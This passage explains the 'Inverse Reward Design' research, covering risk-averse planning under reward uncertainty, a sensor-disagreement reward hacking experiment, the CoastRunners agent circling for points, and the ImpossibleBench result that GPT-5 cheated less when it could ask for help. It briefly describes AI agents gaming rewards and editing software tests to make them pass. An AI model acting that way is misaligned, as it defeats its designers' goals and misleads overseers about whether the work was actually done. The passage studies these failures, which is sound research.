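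The robot's next move depends on how it handles uncertainty. Suppose a route across lava carries a penalty of 10 if lava is harmless and 16 if it is not, while a detour carries a penalty of 14. If the two possibilities are equally likely, the lava route's average penalty is 13, so a robot that minimises the average penalty will take it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot plan for the worst goal it considers plausible, so it takes the detour.

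"Inverse Reward Design" also tests a simple form of reward hacking. Two sensors agreed about the terrain in training but later disagreed about some cells, which one sensor wrongly identified as the target. A robot that took its reward literally went to those cells, while the robot using inverse reward design headed for a target on which both sensors agreed. The method also reduced contact with lava when the robot had no lava detector and had to work from raw measurements, though it did worse when a terrain classifier had already misclassified the lava.

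The same reasoning could apply to software tests. A rule that all tests must pass may have worked well while agents could change only the program. If an agent later gains permission to edit the tests, it should not treat the rule as evidence that the designer approves of editing them.

Inverse reward design relies on the stated reward having worked in the original setting. In CoastRunners it had not, because the points OpenAI used as the reward led the agent to circle even there. A robot that assumed OpenAI was good at designing rewards would take the circling as evidence that OpenAI wanted it. The method is therefore better suited to a measure that fails in new conditions than to one that was wrong from the start.

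Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Their method requires the true goal to be among those the robot considers, and their experiments use only simple rewards that are weighted sums of features. Planning for the worst also makes the robot avoid pleasant surprises, such as an unexpected pot of gold. They suggest that the robot use its uncertainty to decide when to question the designer. ImpossibleBench tested a simpler version of this by letting agents ask for human help, which greatly reduced GPT-5's cheating.
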